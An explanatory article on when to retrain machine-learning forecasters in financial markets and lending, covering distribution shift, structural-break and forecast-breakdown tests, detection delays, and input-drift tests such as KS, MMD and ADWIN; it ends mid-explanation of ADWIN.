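# When to retrain learned forecasting models in financial markets: detecting change and limiting overfitting

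## What retraining a market forecaster involves

A market forecasting model uses today's information to estimate a quantity that later prices will reveal, usually an asset's return (its percentage gain or loss over a day or a month) or its volatility (how widely those returns swing). Funds, banks and trading firms use the estimates to decide what to buy, what to sell and how much risk to carry. Many older models are linear regressions, but a growing number of models are neural networks. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* credits neural networks with driving the strategies of the trading firm, which fills about $400 billion of orders a day. Training fits a network's parameters to past data, and they then stay fixed while the market changes, until retraining fits them again.

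### From past data to a trade

A network might forecast next month's return for each of a thousand stocks. Its inputs for each stock might be the company's size, its profits relative to its assets, its return over the past year and current interest rates. The network multiplies these inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. It repeats this several times to produce one number, the forecast. A volatility forecaster can have the same structure but use other inputs, mainly the size of recent price moves.

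Training sets the parameters. The owner collects past examples, each pairing the inputs on some date with the return that followed, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the average squared error. The owner chooses other settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. This usually involves trying several values and comparing the resulting networks on validation data, which is not used to fit the parameters.

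In Jane Street's podcast interview *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), the researcher In Young Cho says that having a model is only half the work, because the firm must then work out how to act on its predictions and build systems that do so reliably. A retrained network gives somewhat different forecasts for every stock, so the portfolio changes, and those trades cost money even when the new forecasts are no better.

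### The choices inside "retrain"

The most visible choice is when to retrain. The owner of a model can refit it on a schedule, at fixed intervals regardless of whether the data have changed. The owner can also wait for a trigger, such as a rise in forecast error or a signal from a drift detector (an algorithm that monitors a stream of data or errors for change). *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of models that run on live data streams, describes most teams as retraining nightly, when a dashboard alarm fires, or when somebody notices a problem. It attributes the popularity of fixed schedules partly to a lack of evidence about when smarter methods do better.

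The owner must then choose a training window, which is the span of past data used to fit the model. A rolling window has a fixed length, such as the latest five years, so each refit adds the newest data and drops the oldest. An expanding window keeps all past data. A short window leaves few examples to learn from, while a long one includes data from conditions that may no longer hold. Formal bounds exist for this tradeoff and are explained in the section on 17 US industry portfolios.

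Full retraining discards the current parameters and fits the model from scratch. An incremental update starts from the current parameters and continues training on recent data. It usually takes less computation, and the network retains some of what it learned from earlier data. This helps if the old relationships still hold, but can make forecasts worse if they have changed.

A refit can also reuse last year's learning rate and other settings, or search for new ones. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) makes a similar distinction between re-estimating a model's parameters and reselecting its form, and tests reselection on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. It uses exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages that favour recent values. The choice of form made little difference on average, so searching on a fixed schedule,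 which takes less computation, was about as accurate as searching every period. These models have only a handful of parameters, and most M4 series are far easier to predict than returns, so the result doesn't settle whether a neural network needs a new learning rate each year. It is still a reason to require evidence that a new search improves forecasts. Searching is also riskier with returns because the validation data are noisy, and each extra setting tried adds to the chance that a poor one scores well by luck.

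A newly trained network does not have to be deployed. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) tests a rule for cryptocurrency markets that keeps the existing model until a challenger has beaten it on fresh data. Over 48 weeks, the rule avoided 414 of 528 proposed model changes and still forecast better than replacing the model on a fixed schedule. The gain in accuracy over the strongest alternative, continuous maintenance, was tiny, at about 455 units of log loss (a penalty on probability forecasts) per million predictions.

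A firm that switches from refitting its model on all history every year to updating it incrementally every month changes the timing, the data and the starting point for training all at once. If its forecasts improve, the firm cannot tell which change helped.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any change over time in P(x, y), the joint distribution of a model's inputs x and the return y it predicts. Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), a change in either factor can cause it.

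In covariate shift, only P(x) changes. Suppose a wave of young, loss-making technology companies joins the stock market. The typical inputs change, but a company with given characteristics has the same expected return as before. The network was trained on few such companies, so it must extrapolate. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, point out that covariate shift alone can badly hurt flexible models with many inputs.

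In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose that stocks with low prices relative to their accounting value beat expensive ones by half a percent a month in one decade but do no better in the next. The inputs may look the same as before, but the best forecast for those inputs is now different.

The type of shift affects which data belong in the training window. After a pure covariate shift, the old examples are still correct but too sparse in the region that now matters, so the owner can keep them and add new ones. After a concept shift, a model trained on the old examples would learn a relationship between inputs and outcomes that no longer holds.

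### Why market relationships change

Some causes come from the wider economy. The extra return that investors demand for bearing risk varies over the business cycle, and governments and central banks change policy. Capponi and colleagues give the example of a manager who fitted a model in mid-1990 on the previous five years. The oil shock of August 1990 then changed how company characteristics and returns went together, in ways those five years barely contained. Jane Street calls market data "regime-y" and lists pandemics, elections and new regulations among the reasons. (A regime is a stretch of time in which the data follow roughly one distribution.)

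Traders themselves cause other changes. In Jane Street's *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026), Eric Mannes, who helps lead the firm's work on data from outside the exchanges, says that a market pattern disappears as traders compete to profit from it, unlike a physical effect, which remains after someone discovers it. Traders buy assets that look cheap based on the pattern, which raises the price and leaves less profit for the next buyer.

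McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much of a known pattern survives. They collected 97 characteristics that academic studies had linked to later stock returns. For most of them, they tracked a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original study's sample period, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication. These averages cover different years for different predictors. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample period and publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the sample period.

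McLean and Pontiff use the first decline to measure data mining, the tendency of researchers to report whatever looked strongest in their sample, because that decline mostly predates wide knowledge of the pattern. Some traders will have found the pattern early, so 26% is an upper bound on that bias. The remaining 32 percentage points are then a lower bound on the effect of investors reading the research and trading on it. Returns fell further where the stocks were cheap to trade, which is consistent with that explanation.

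Part of the lost profit is due to data mining, where the relationship was never as strong as the sample suggested and nothing in the market changed. The rest is due to real concept shift. Refitting on newer data can shrink the forecasts to their proper size in both cases, but it can't bring the lost profit back.

Chen and Welch (2026) update the evidence in *What Useful Alphas?* with about 200 such portfolios. The median portfolio earned 0.48% a month through 2005 and 0.19% afterwards, or 0.07% excluding the smallest companies. Chen and Welch attribute the decline to publication and to cheaper, faster trading. US share prices moved from fractions to decimals in 2001 and algorithmic trading spread, so a pattern could fade whether or not anyone had published it. Each portfolio uses one predictor, and the study does not cover networks that combine many.

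### Measuring a forecaster

This literature often uses three measures, and a simple example shows how they differ. A model forecasts one day's returns, in percent, for four stocks.

| Stock | Forecast | Realised return | Squared error | Squared return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 3.24 | 4 |
| B | 0.1 | −2 | 4.41 | 4 |
| C | −0.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1 |
| D | −0.2 | −1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Total | | | 9.50 | 10 |

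Out-of-sample R² is the fraction by which a model's forecasts reduce squared error on later, unseen returns, relative to a benchmark forecast. If always forecasting zero gives a squared error of 10 and the model's is 9.50, R² is 1 − 9.50/10 = 0.05. Some studies use the historical average return as the benchmark, but Capponi and colleagues prefer zero because the average is a noisy estimate and often forecasts worse.

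The information coefficient is the correlation, on one date, between predicted and realised returns across assets. Here it is 0.30. Some papers correlate the rankings instead, which gives 0.40. Multiplying every forecast by ten leaves the information coefficient at 0.30, because the pattern across stocks is the same, but R² falls to −0.40, because the forecasts are far too large. That would matter to a trader who sizes bets by the forecast, but might not to one who only ranks stocks.

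The Sharpe ratio measures a trading strategy's performance over time. It is the average excess return (the return above a safe interest rate) divided by the standard deviation of the excess returns. A strategy with an average excess return of 0.6% a month and a standard deviation of 2% has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30. If the months are independent, multiplying by √12 gives a yearly ratio of about 1.04.

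### Decay or bad luck

These toy numbers are close to good real results. On 17 US industry portfolios, the best method in Capponi and colleagues' comparison reached a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.049 and raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33. It still left about 95% of the squared variation unexplained. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the problem to the exceptionally low ratio of signal to noise in daily returns and a list of candidate predictors that grows fast relative to the data. In the Jane Street interview, Cho describes a hundred units of data in which only one is useful and nothing marks which one it is.

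A losing year is weak evidence that a forecasting model has decayed. A strategy with a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 and independent, normally distributed monthly returns has about a 15% chance of losing money over a year. If its model had decayed completely, the chance would be 50%. An owner who initially put the probability of complete decay at 10% should therefore raise it only to about 27% after a losing year. It would take about 44 months to distinguish the healthy strategy's average return from zero at the usual two standard errors, and the market may well have changed again by then.

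An owner who checks daily forecasts for hundreds of stocks learns faster than this, but not hundreds of times faster, because stocks move together. A large set of results doesn't remove the problem either. Chen and Welch measured the variance of their portfolios' t-statistics (average return divided by its standard error) after 2005, excluding the smallest companies. Pure chance would give a variance of about 1. They found 1.09, which implies that only about 8% of the differences between good and bad predictors came from something other than luck.

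### When a new model is worth its cost

The owner should retrain when the expected loss from keeping the old model exceeds the cost of a new one plus the risk that the new one is worse. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) gives a compact version of this rule, under which the owner retrains when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of a needless refit divided by the cost of keeping the old model through a shift. If a needless refit costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, a refit is worth the money once the owner expects the model to stay stale for more than two days.

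Katz counts the danger of a worse model within the cost of the refit. In markets it is large enough to deserve its own term. Let q be the probability that the relationship has changed and K the number of months until the next chance to refit. Let g be the monthly gain from a new model if there was a change, h the monthly harm from a new model if there wasn't, and c the cost of refitting and switching. The rule is then to retrain if

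q × K × g > c + (1 − q) × K × h.

With the 27% from the losing year and values invented for illustration (K = 3, g = $50,000 and c = $20,000), the left side is $40,500. If a needless refit does no harm (h = 0), the owner should retrain. If the new network, fitted to a noisier or shorter sample, would forecast worse by $15,000 a month, the right side is $52,850 and the owner should keep the old one. The decision changes when h is about $9,400 a month, and hardly anyone knows h that precisely.

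*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that retraining does not always help after a detected change. Even after a real break, there may at first be too few new examples to fit a better model, which lowers g. Delay also matters because, as *When to Retrain* stresses, the stale model keeps making predictions while its replacement trains. Katz also concedes that the framework suits some trading systems poorly. If a model updates on every batch of data, there is no separate retraining decision, and the question becomes how much to learn from each observation.

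### More data or a changed world

A refit can help even when the market hasn't changed, because the new fit uses more examples. This benefit is easily confused with adaptation, as in the results of *FinSMART* (2026), a system that learns to score financial news from the returns that followed it. One version trained on articles up to the end of 2018 and then stayed fixed. The other refitted every six months from mid-2019, on a collection of articles that ran to June 2021. The fixed version made a cumulative return of 265% and the retrained one 406%. A changed market is a plausible reason for the difference, since the test period includes the start of the pandemic, but the retrained version also had more data, because its first refit used all the articles to date. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

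A cleaner test is to fit the same network to the older five years of a ten-year history, to the latest five and to all ten, then score all three models on the same later period. The first two have equal amounts of data, so if the recent one is consistently better, that suggests the market has changed. If those two tie and the ten-year model beats both, the gain comes from having more data. Katz suggests a similar check that takes less work, in which the model's owner fits a small "shadow" model only to recent data and compares it with the model in use. If the shadow model does clearly better despite having less data, the market has probably changed. If both do badly, the problem may be in the inputs or the data pipeline.

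The two kinds of gain also call for different timing. The benefit of more data is fairly predictable and shrinks as history accumulates: six more months enlarge a one-year sample by half and a twenty-year sample by 2.5%. Retraining on a schedule captures this benefit without any test for change. The benefit of adapting depends on when the market changes, and the owner may have to discard old data as well as add new data to get it.

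## Tests for a change in a model's parameters: the US equity premium

To adapt to a market change, the owner of a model first has to know that one has happened. Economists developed the standard tests for this on linear regressions, and a favourite case is the US equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the return on short-term government debt (Treasury bills). The usual regression is

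premium(t) = γ₀ + γ₁ × x(t − 1) + ε(t),

where x is a predictor known one period earlier and ε is whatever the predictor leaves unexplained. A popular choice of x is the dividend yield, roughly the past year's dividends divided by the share price. A positive γ₁ means that high dividends relative to price tend to precede high returns.

In a model with only two parameters, a structural break (a date at which the parameters change) shifts or tilts the line that relates yields to later returns. Such a break is hard to see in the data because the premium varies so much from year to year. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) reports an average premium of 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%, more than three times the average.

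### Breaks at known and unknown dates

Suppose an analyst suspects that the regression changed in 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures. Gregory Chow's 1960 test fits the regression once to the whole sample, then separately to the years before and after that date. Call the three sums of squared errors S, S₁ and S₂. With T observations and k parameters, the test statistic is

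F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (T − 2k)].

The numerator is the improvement in fit from splitting the sample, per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement is evidence of a change only if it exceeds what chance would produce. If the parameters never changed and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F follows a known distribution. For example, with 80 yearly observations and invented sums of S = 2.80 and S₁ + S₂ = 2.60, F = (0.20/2) ÷ (2.60/76) = 2.92, just under the 5% critical value of about 3.12. Splitting the sample removed 7% of the squared error, which isn't enough to reject a stable relationship.

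Chow's critical value holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the returns. Someone who notices a crash in 1974 and then tests 1974 has already searched the sample. Donald Andrews's 1993 test computes F at every candidate date and keeps the largest value, called SupF. The largest of many noisy numbers is often big even when nothing has changed, so the critical value must be higher. For two parameters, with candidate dates limited to the middle 70% of the sample, it is about 5.9. In the 80-year example, the best split must reduce the squared error by about 13%, compared with 7.6% for a date fixed in advance.

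Andrews does not test for breaks near the ends of the sample because a line fitted to only a few years is too erratic. In the example, this excludes break dates in the latest 12 years, which matter most to someone deciding whether to retrain.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. In the sequential version, the analyst finds the best single break, searches each of the two segments for another, and picks the one that lowers the squared error most. The analyst keeps this extra break if it passes another F test, again with critical values that allow for the search, and repeats the process until no new break passes. The analyst must also set a minimum segment length. With a long minimum, the method misses short regimes.

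### Adding up forecast errors

The CUSUM test of Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) does not require candidate break dates. Each year, the analyst fits the regression to the data so far, forecasts the next year's premium and divides the forecast error by its expected standard deviation. CUSUM is the running total of these scaled errors. While the relationship is stable, positive and negative errors roughly offset each other. After a break, the errors may be mostly positive or mostly negative, so the total drifts away from zero. At the 5% level, the test signals a break if the total leaves a band that widens steadily from ±0.948 × √(T − k) to three times that width. For 80 yearly observations, the band widens from ±8.4 to ±25 standard deviations.

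The test can miss a change in γ₁ if the dividend yield spends as much time above its average as below it, because the resulting errors have opposite signs and cancel. A variant, CUSUMQ, avoids this by adding up squared errors. Welch and Goyal used it on data from 1927 and rejected stability for every monthly model and nearly all the yearly ones. But CUSUMQ also responds to a change in the variance of returns. Stocks were far more volatile in the 1930s than in the decades that followed, so these rejections are weak evidence that γ₁ itself changed.

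CUSUM can also run backwards. *Market Timing and Return Prediction Under Model Instability* starts from the newest observation and works back to find the date of the latest break, then fits the model only to the data after that break. Capponi and colleagues choose the training window directly, without dating a break, as the section on 17 US industry portfolios explains.

### Looking back and watching live

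In their original form, all of these tests are meant to be run once on a fixed sample. Rerunning one every month raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Real monthly tests share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, published by the Bank of England, describes this as the main obstacle to continuous monitoring. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that a test repeated indefinitely will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one.

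Their remedy is a boundary that widens fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm fixed, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose the owner has m past observations from a stable period and has since collected n new ones. A boundary of this kind for the CUSUM of new errors is

√[(m + n) × (5.99 + ln((m + n)/m))].

If nothing ever changes, the total has about a 5% chance of ever crossing it in either direction.

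The drawback is a long delay before the test detects a change. With 240 months of history, the boundary after 120 new months is 48 standard deviations, so the errors must average 0.40 standard deviations in the same direction over ten years to cross it. Using the yearly figures above, that is an error of about 2 percentage points a month, or five times the average equity premium. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that detection time depends on the size of the change, when the break falls within the monitoring period, and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is low for the equity premium.

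### Testing the forecasts instead

A model's owner cares about parameters only because they affect forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, therefore test the forecasts directly. For each new forecast, they compute the "surprise loss", which is the loss on that forecast (its squared error, say) minus the average loss in the sample used for fitting. If the model performs as its past suggests, surprise losses average about zero. The test statistic is

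t = √n × (average surprise loss) ÷ σ̂,

where n is the number of forecasts and σ̂ is a standard error that allows for correlation over time. A value above 1.645 signals a breakdown at the 5% level. The test is one-sided, because forecasts that turn out better than expected are usually no reason for concern.

Giacomini and Rossi list two advantages of the breakdown test over break tests. Most break tests can indicate a change in the parameters (concept shift) when only the predictors' distribution has changed (covariate shift). The breakdown test avoids this because it doesn't refit the model on each part of the sample. It can also be better at detecting recurring breaks, though break tests are better at detecting permanent changes.

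The breakdown test has a serious weakness for returns because a rise in volatility also counts as a breakdown. Suppose a model has a monthly R² of 1%. If its signal vanishes but its forecasts keep varying as before, its squared error rises by about 2%. If the market's monthly volatility instead rises from 4% to 5%, the squared error rises by 56%. A breakdown test on raw squared errors would therefore mostly measure volatility. Higher volatility also raises the squared error of a benchmark, such as a forecast of zero, so subtracting the benchmark's error removes most of this effect.

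Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, goes further and advises forecasters not to test parameters at all. Rossi shows that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change. Suppose that y = βx + ε and the forecaster always predicts zero. The expected squared error is the variance of ε plus β² times the variance of x. If β halves while the variance of x quadruples, the expected error stays the same. If x becomes more variable while β stays the same, the expected error grows without a parameter break.

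This argument is sound for judging forecasts but less so for deciding when to retrain. In another of Rossi's cases, y is unpredictable at first, then becomes predictable from x, while an offsetting fall in noise keeps the squared error of the zero forecast constant. A monitor on that forecast would detect no change, yet a refit that used x would improve the forecasts. Tests on a model's errors can detect that it has got worse but not that a better model has become possible, which is a reason to fit challengers from time to time even when no alarm has sounded.

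### Which tests work on a neural network

Chow's comparison makes little sense for a network's full set of parameters. Reordering the hidden units changes the list of parameters without changing the forecasts, and two training runs on the same data can produce very different parameters but similar forecasts. A network also usually has too many parameters for the F distribution to apply.

The owner can instead treat the frozen network's forecast as the only predictor in a small regression:

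return = a + b × forecast + error.

If b is 1, the forecasts are the right size, and if it is near 0, they no longer predict returns. This regression has two parameters, like the one for the equity premium, so the tests of Chow, Andrews, and Bai and Perron also apply here, as does CUSUM. Every forecast must be made on data that the network did not train on. Otherwise b will look high during the training period and drop on the first day of live use, and the test will date a false break to that day. With many stocks, the standard errors must also allow for stocks moving together.

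A more detailed test uses the last layer, which in most forecasting networks is a linear regression on the outputs of the layer before it. The owner freezes the earlier layers, fits the last-layer weights separately to two later spans of data and tests whether they differ. This can detect a change in how the network should combine its features even when b barely moves. But a layer with 32 inputs has 33 parameters, and testing them takes far more data than testing two. The test also cannot detect a new relationship that the frozen features don't capture.

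For a large network, loss on held-out data is a safer baseline for the breakdown test than training loss. Even for a stable linear regression with k parameters fitted to m observations, out-of-sample error exceeds in-sample error by about 2k/m of the noise variance, or 1.7% with two parameters and 240 months. Giacomini and Rossi correct for this overfitting, and their theory covers common estimators such as least squares and maximum likelihood. But a large network can fit its training data so closely that almost any live loss looks like a breakdown, and their correction is not guaranteed to be adequate in that case. With a held-out baseline and a frozen network, the test compares two averages of out-of-sample losses, though repeated checks still need a monitoring boundary.

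### How many breaks, and when

Researchers agree that regressions predicting US returns are unstable, but they agree less on when the regressions changed. In *Structural Breaks and Predictive Regression Models of Aggregate U.S. Stock Returns*, Rapach and Wohar (2006) tested eight financial predictors on quarterly postwar returns, which they adjusted for inflation rather than measuring relative to Treasury bill returns. They used the SupF and Bai–Perron tests, among others, and set some of the critical values with a bootstrap (repeated simulation from the data). For the S&P 500, they found strong evidence of breaks in five of the eight regressions and some evidence in the other three. For an equal-weighted index, they found evidence in only four of the eight.

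In *How Stable are Financial Prediction Models*, Paye and Timmermann found breaks for the vast majority of a large set of US stock portfolios, sorted by size and industry, and 18 international ones. The most common US break dates were 1966, 1974, 1983 and 1990. The 1966 and 1974 breaks appear to have come from changes in the coefficients on the Treasury-bill rate and the default premium (the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds). In 1983 the coefficients on the Treasury-bill rate and on the gap between long and short interest rates changed, and in 1990 those on the dividend yield and the default premium did. Many predictors remained significant after the latest break, although the predictable part of returns had shrunk.

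In *Predictability and Breaks*, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) used a model that treats the number and timing of breaks as uncertain. They matched the break dates to the Great Depression, the Second World War and changes at the Federal Reserve in 1979 and 1982. These matches are plausible, but US history has enough large events that most dates would fall near one. *Autocorrelation, structural breaks and the predictive ability of dividend yield* (2009) found that up to 11 years passed between breaks in data from 1946 to 1989.

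The relationship may change gradually rather than in steps. Calonaci, Kapetanios and Price (2022) let it drift smoothly in US data from 1952 to 2019. Their approach tended to forecast better than a model with sudden shifts located by the Bai–Perron test or one that switches between regimes. If the change is gradual, a break test will still give a date, and an owner who discards all the data before it will lose some that was only slightly out of date.

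### Yearly refits did not rescue the predictors

Welch and Goyal tested each predictor out of sample, using only data that an investor would have had at the time. Each year, starting 20 years into the predictor's history, they refitted the regression to all past data and forecast the next year's premium, which amounts to scheduled retraining on an expanding window. They used the historical average premium as the benchmark.

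Out-of-sample prediction of the US equity premium mostly failed. Forecasts from the dividend yield had an adjusted out-of-sample R² of −1.93% over all years and −20.79% over the 30 years to 2005. A regression on nearly all the predictors together explained 13.81% of the in-sample variation, but its out-of-sample R² was −139%. It was refitted every year, but each refit produced another overfitted model.

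Critics replied that out-of-sample tests have low power, so a real relationship could fail them by chance. Welch and Goyal's best answer is that their forecasts were good early and bad late, whereas forecasts that suffer only from noisy estimates should improve as the sample grows. For the ratio of companies' book value to market value, they also simulated a stable relationship, and none of the simulated forecasts did as badly as the real ones. This is good evidence against a stable relationship, but it doesn't establish that a real relationship broke down, because, as Rossi notes, data mining can produce the same pattern.

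Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, using data to the end of 2021 and adding 29 variables from more recent papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's version with data to 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists each predictor's coefficient in the two halves of its sample. The table gives these coefficients for some of the older predictors.

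| Predictor | Data | First-half coefficient | Second-half coefficient | Out-of-sample R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | Monthly | 0.74 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Earnings-to-price ratio | Monthly | 0.97 | 0.04 | −1.24 |
| Book-to-market ratio | Monthly | 1.02 | −0.02 | −1.35 |
| Treasury-bill rate | Monthly | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | Quarterly | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26 |

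The dividend yield's coefficient fell by four fifths between the two halves of the sample, but a Chow test at the midpoint would probably not reject stability, even with decades of monthly data. The full-sample estimate is 0.26 with a t-statistic of 1.03, so its standard error is about 0.25. If the two halves are equally informative, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of about 0.50, and the drop of 0.59 is only 1.2 standard errors. Instability alone does not make a predictor useless, since the investment-to-capital ratio's coefficient fell by more than half and the ratio still forecast well.

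### How long detection takes

The delay before a test can detect a change depends mostly on how large the lost signal was relative to its noise. Suppose a strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, which then fell to 0. Measured in units of yearly volatility, the average return over N years has a standard error of 1/√N. A one-sided 5% test signals decay when the average falls below 1 − 1.645/√N. For an 80% chance of this when the true value is 0, that threshold must equal 0.842/√N. Solving gives

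N = (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 6.2 years.

Switching to monthly or daily returns doesn't help, because the Sharpe ratio per period shrinks as the number of periods grows.

A change in the equity premium regression takes even longer to detect. If a monthly R² of 1% disappears completely, the same calculation gives about 612 months, or 51 years. Paye and Timmermann's US break dates are seven to nine years apart, so several more breaks would probably occur before a test on live data could reliably detect the first.

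A model that ranks many stocks gives much more information each day. Take a daily information coefficient that averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and let the average fall to 0. The test needs

N = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.10/0.05]² ≈ 25 trading days.

This is a very strong signal, though. Its daily ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.5, or almost 8 when annualized like a Sharpe ratio. With the same standard deviation, detection takes about 155 trading days if the average coefficient is 0.02 and about two and a half years if it is 0.01. Smith and Timmermann also found a benefit in practice from using many stocks at once, which let them detect breaks in return models with little delay and forecast significantly more accurately than existing methods.

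These figures assume that observations are independent, that their standard deviation is constant, and that the owner knows the old average and when to start counting. If the coefficient has a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, decaying geometrically at longer lags, the test needs about 46 days instead of 25. If the model forecasts returns over the next 20 days, consecutive daily readings overlap almost entirely, and collecting 25 non-overlapping readings takes about 500 trading days. Repeating a 5% test on each new block of 25 days means ten tests a year and a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

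An owner can detect a change sooner by tolerating more false alarms. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that the usual tests put too much weight on avoiding false alarms, and they set the significance level according to how harmful it would be to miss a break. At a 20% level with the same 80% power, the delay in detecting a change in the Sharpe ratio falls from 6.2 years to 2.8. Accepting more false alarms is sensible if a needless refit takes little effort and does no harm, but a delay of 2.8 years still leaves a strategy exposed to years of losses.

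A retraining trigger for a stock-ranking model should therefore monitor the daily information coefficient before profit, with a threshold that allows for correlation and repeated testing. For a model that times the whole market once a month, a trigger based on the model's own forecasts would almost always fire too late. Its owner has little choice but to refit it on a schedule and keep it simple enough that each refit does little harm.

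## Tests for a shift in the data: loans and bank transactions

Banks and online lenders must also decide when to retrain their models, and researchers have compared scheduled with triggered retraining more directly on loan and transaction data than on market data. Most of these models predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default or a payment is fraudulent. Banks and lenders can monitor the model's inputs, which are available immediately, and its errors, which are known only once the outcomes are. Tests on either compare old data with new and don't require refitting the model.

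### Comparing old and new inputs

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of one input in two periods. Suppose a lender has the debt-to-income ratios of last year's borrowers and this year's. For every possible ratio, the lender computes the share of each group at or below it. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of last year's borrowers had a ratio of 15% or less, against 30% of this year's, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, D is 0.10. With n old and m new independent observations, the 5% critical value is about

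1.36 × √[(n + m)/(n × m)].

With 1,000 borrowers in each group this is 0.061, so a D of 0.10 counts as a shift.

The critical value shrinks as the groups grow, so in very large datasets the test detects shifts too small to matter. The test is also unreliable for slow-moving inputs such as interest rates. A year of daily rates contains far fewer than 250 independent observations, so the test will find a shift between almost any two neighbouring years.

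The KS test looks at one input at a time, so it misses changes in how inputs move together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues described in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), compares all the inputs jointly. It starts with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two observations a and b are. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The analyst then computes

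MMD² = (average similarity within the old data) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If the two samples come from the same distribution, an old observation is about as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose a model has two standardized inputs, the latest returns on shares and on government bonds. In the old data they are both +1 or both −1, equally often, and in the new data they always have opposite signs. Each input on its own is distributed as before, so D is 0 for both. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.509 within each period and 0.135 between the two, so MMD² is about 0.75.

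To judge whether a value of MMD² is large, the analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the observations into "old" and "new" at random, and recomputes MMD², repeating the shuffle perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values reach the real one, the test indicates a shift. Simple shuffling treats observations as independent, but calm and turbulent market days come in runs, so an analyst with market data should shuffle whole blocks of days. The choice of σ also matters, because the observations all look different from one another if σ is very small and all look alike if it is very large.

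Both tests can be run before any outcomes are known, which is useful to a lender who waits months to see a default. But they measure only covariate shift, so they can't detect a pure concept shift, and a model may still predict well after its inputs have changed.

Sawan Dasari's *When to Retrain* split 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset at the midpoint and ran a KS test on each of 428 inputs. The test found a shift in 190 of them at the 0.1% level, where chance alone would produce less than one. Yet a model trained on earlier data did not get consistently worse on later data. Sample size may be part of the reason, because with 295,000 transactions in each half, a gap of half a percentage point between the two cumulative distributions is significant at that level. Retraining whenever an input shifted would have brought little or no benefit on this dataset.

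### Watching the errors

The error-threshold rule is the simplest test on errors. The owner retrains the model when the average of its most recent errors exceeds a fixed limit. In Dasari's main experiment, the average covers the latest 200 predictions and the limit is 27%, compared with a normal error rate of 23.8%.

That limit could cause frequent false alarms. The normal rate varied by only 1.2 percentage points across baseline runs, but an average of 200 predictions is much noisier than the average of a whole run. If errors are independent, the 200-prediction average has a standard deviation of √(0.238 × 0.762/200), or 3.0 percentage points, and a healthy model will exceed 27% about 13% of the time. A stretch of 5,000 predictions contains 25 separate windows of 200, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 97%. A limit near 32% would cut that chance to roughly 5% but would miss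 smaller changes.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does not need a fixed limit or a fixed window. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to set the window's length from the data, with guaranteed bounds on false alarms and missed changes. It works as follows:

1. Add the newest error to the window, as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.
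2. Consider the ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ errors and a newer part of n₁.
3. For each cut, compare the average error in the two parts.
4. If the averages differ by more than a bound ε for any cut, signal a change and drop the older data. Otherwise keep the whole window, which grows with the next observation.

With n = n₀ + n₁ and h = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), the basic version of the bound is

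ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2h)].

The owner chooses δ, which caps the probability of a false alarm at each step while the true error rate is constant. The n inside the logarithm accounts for the many possible cuts.

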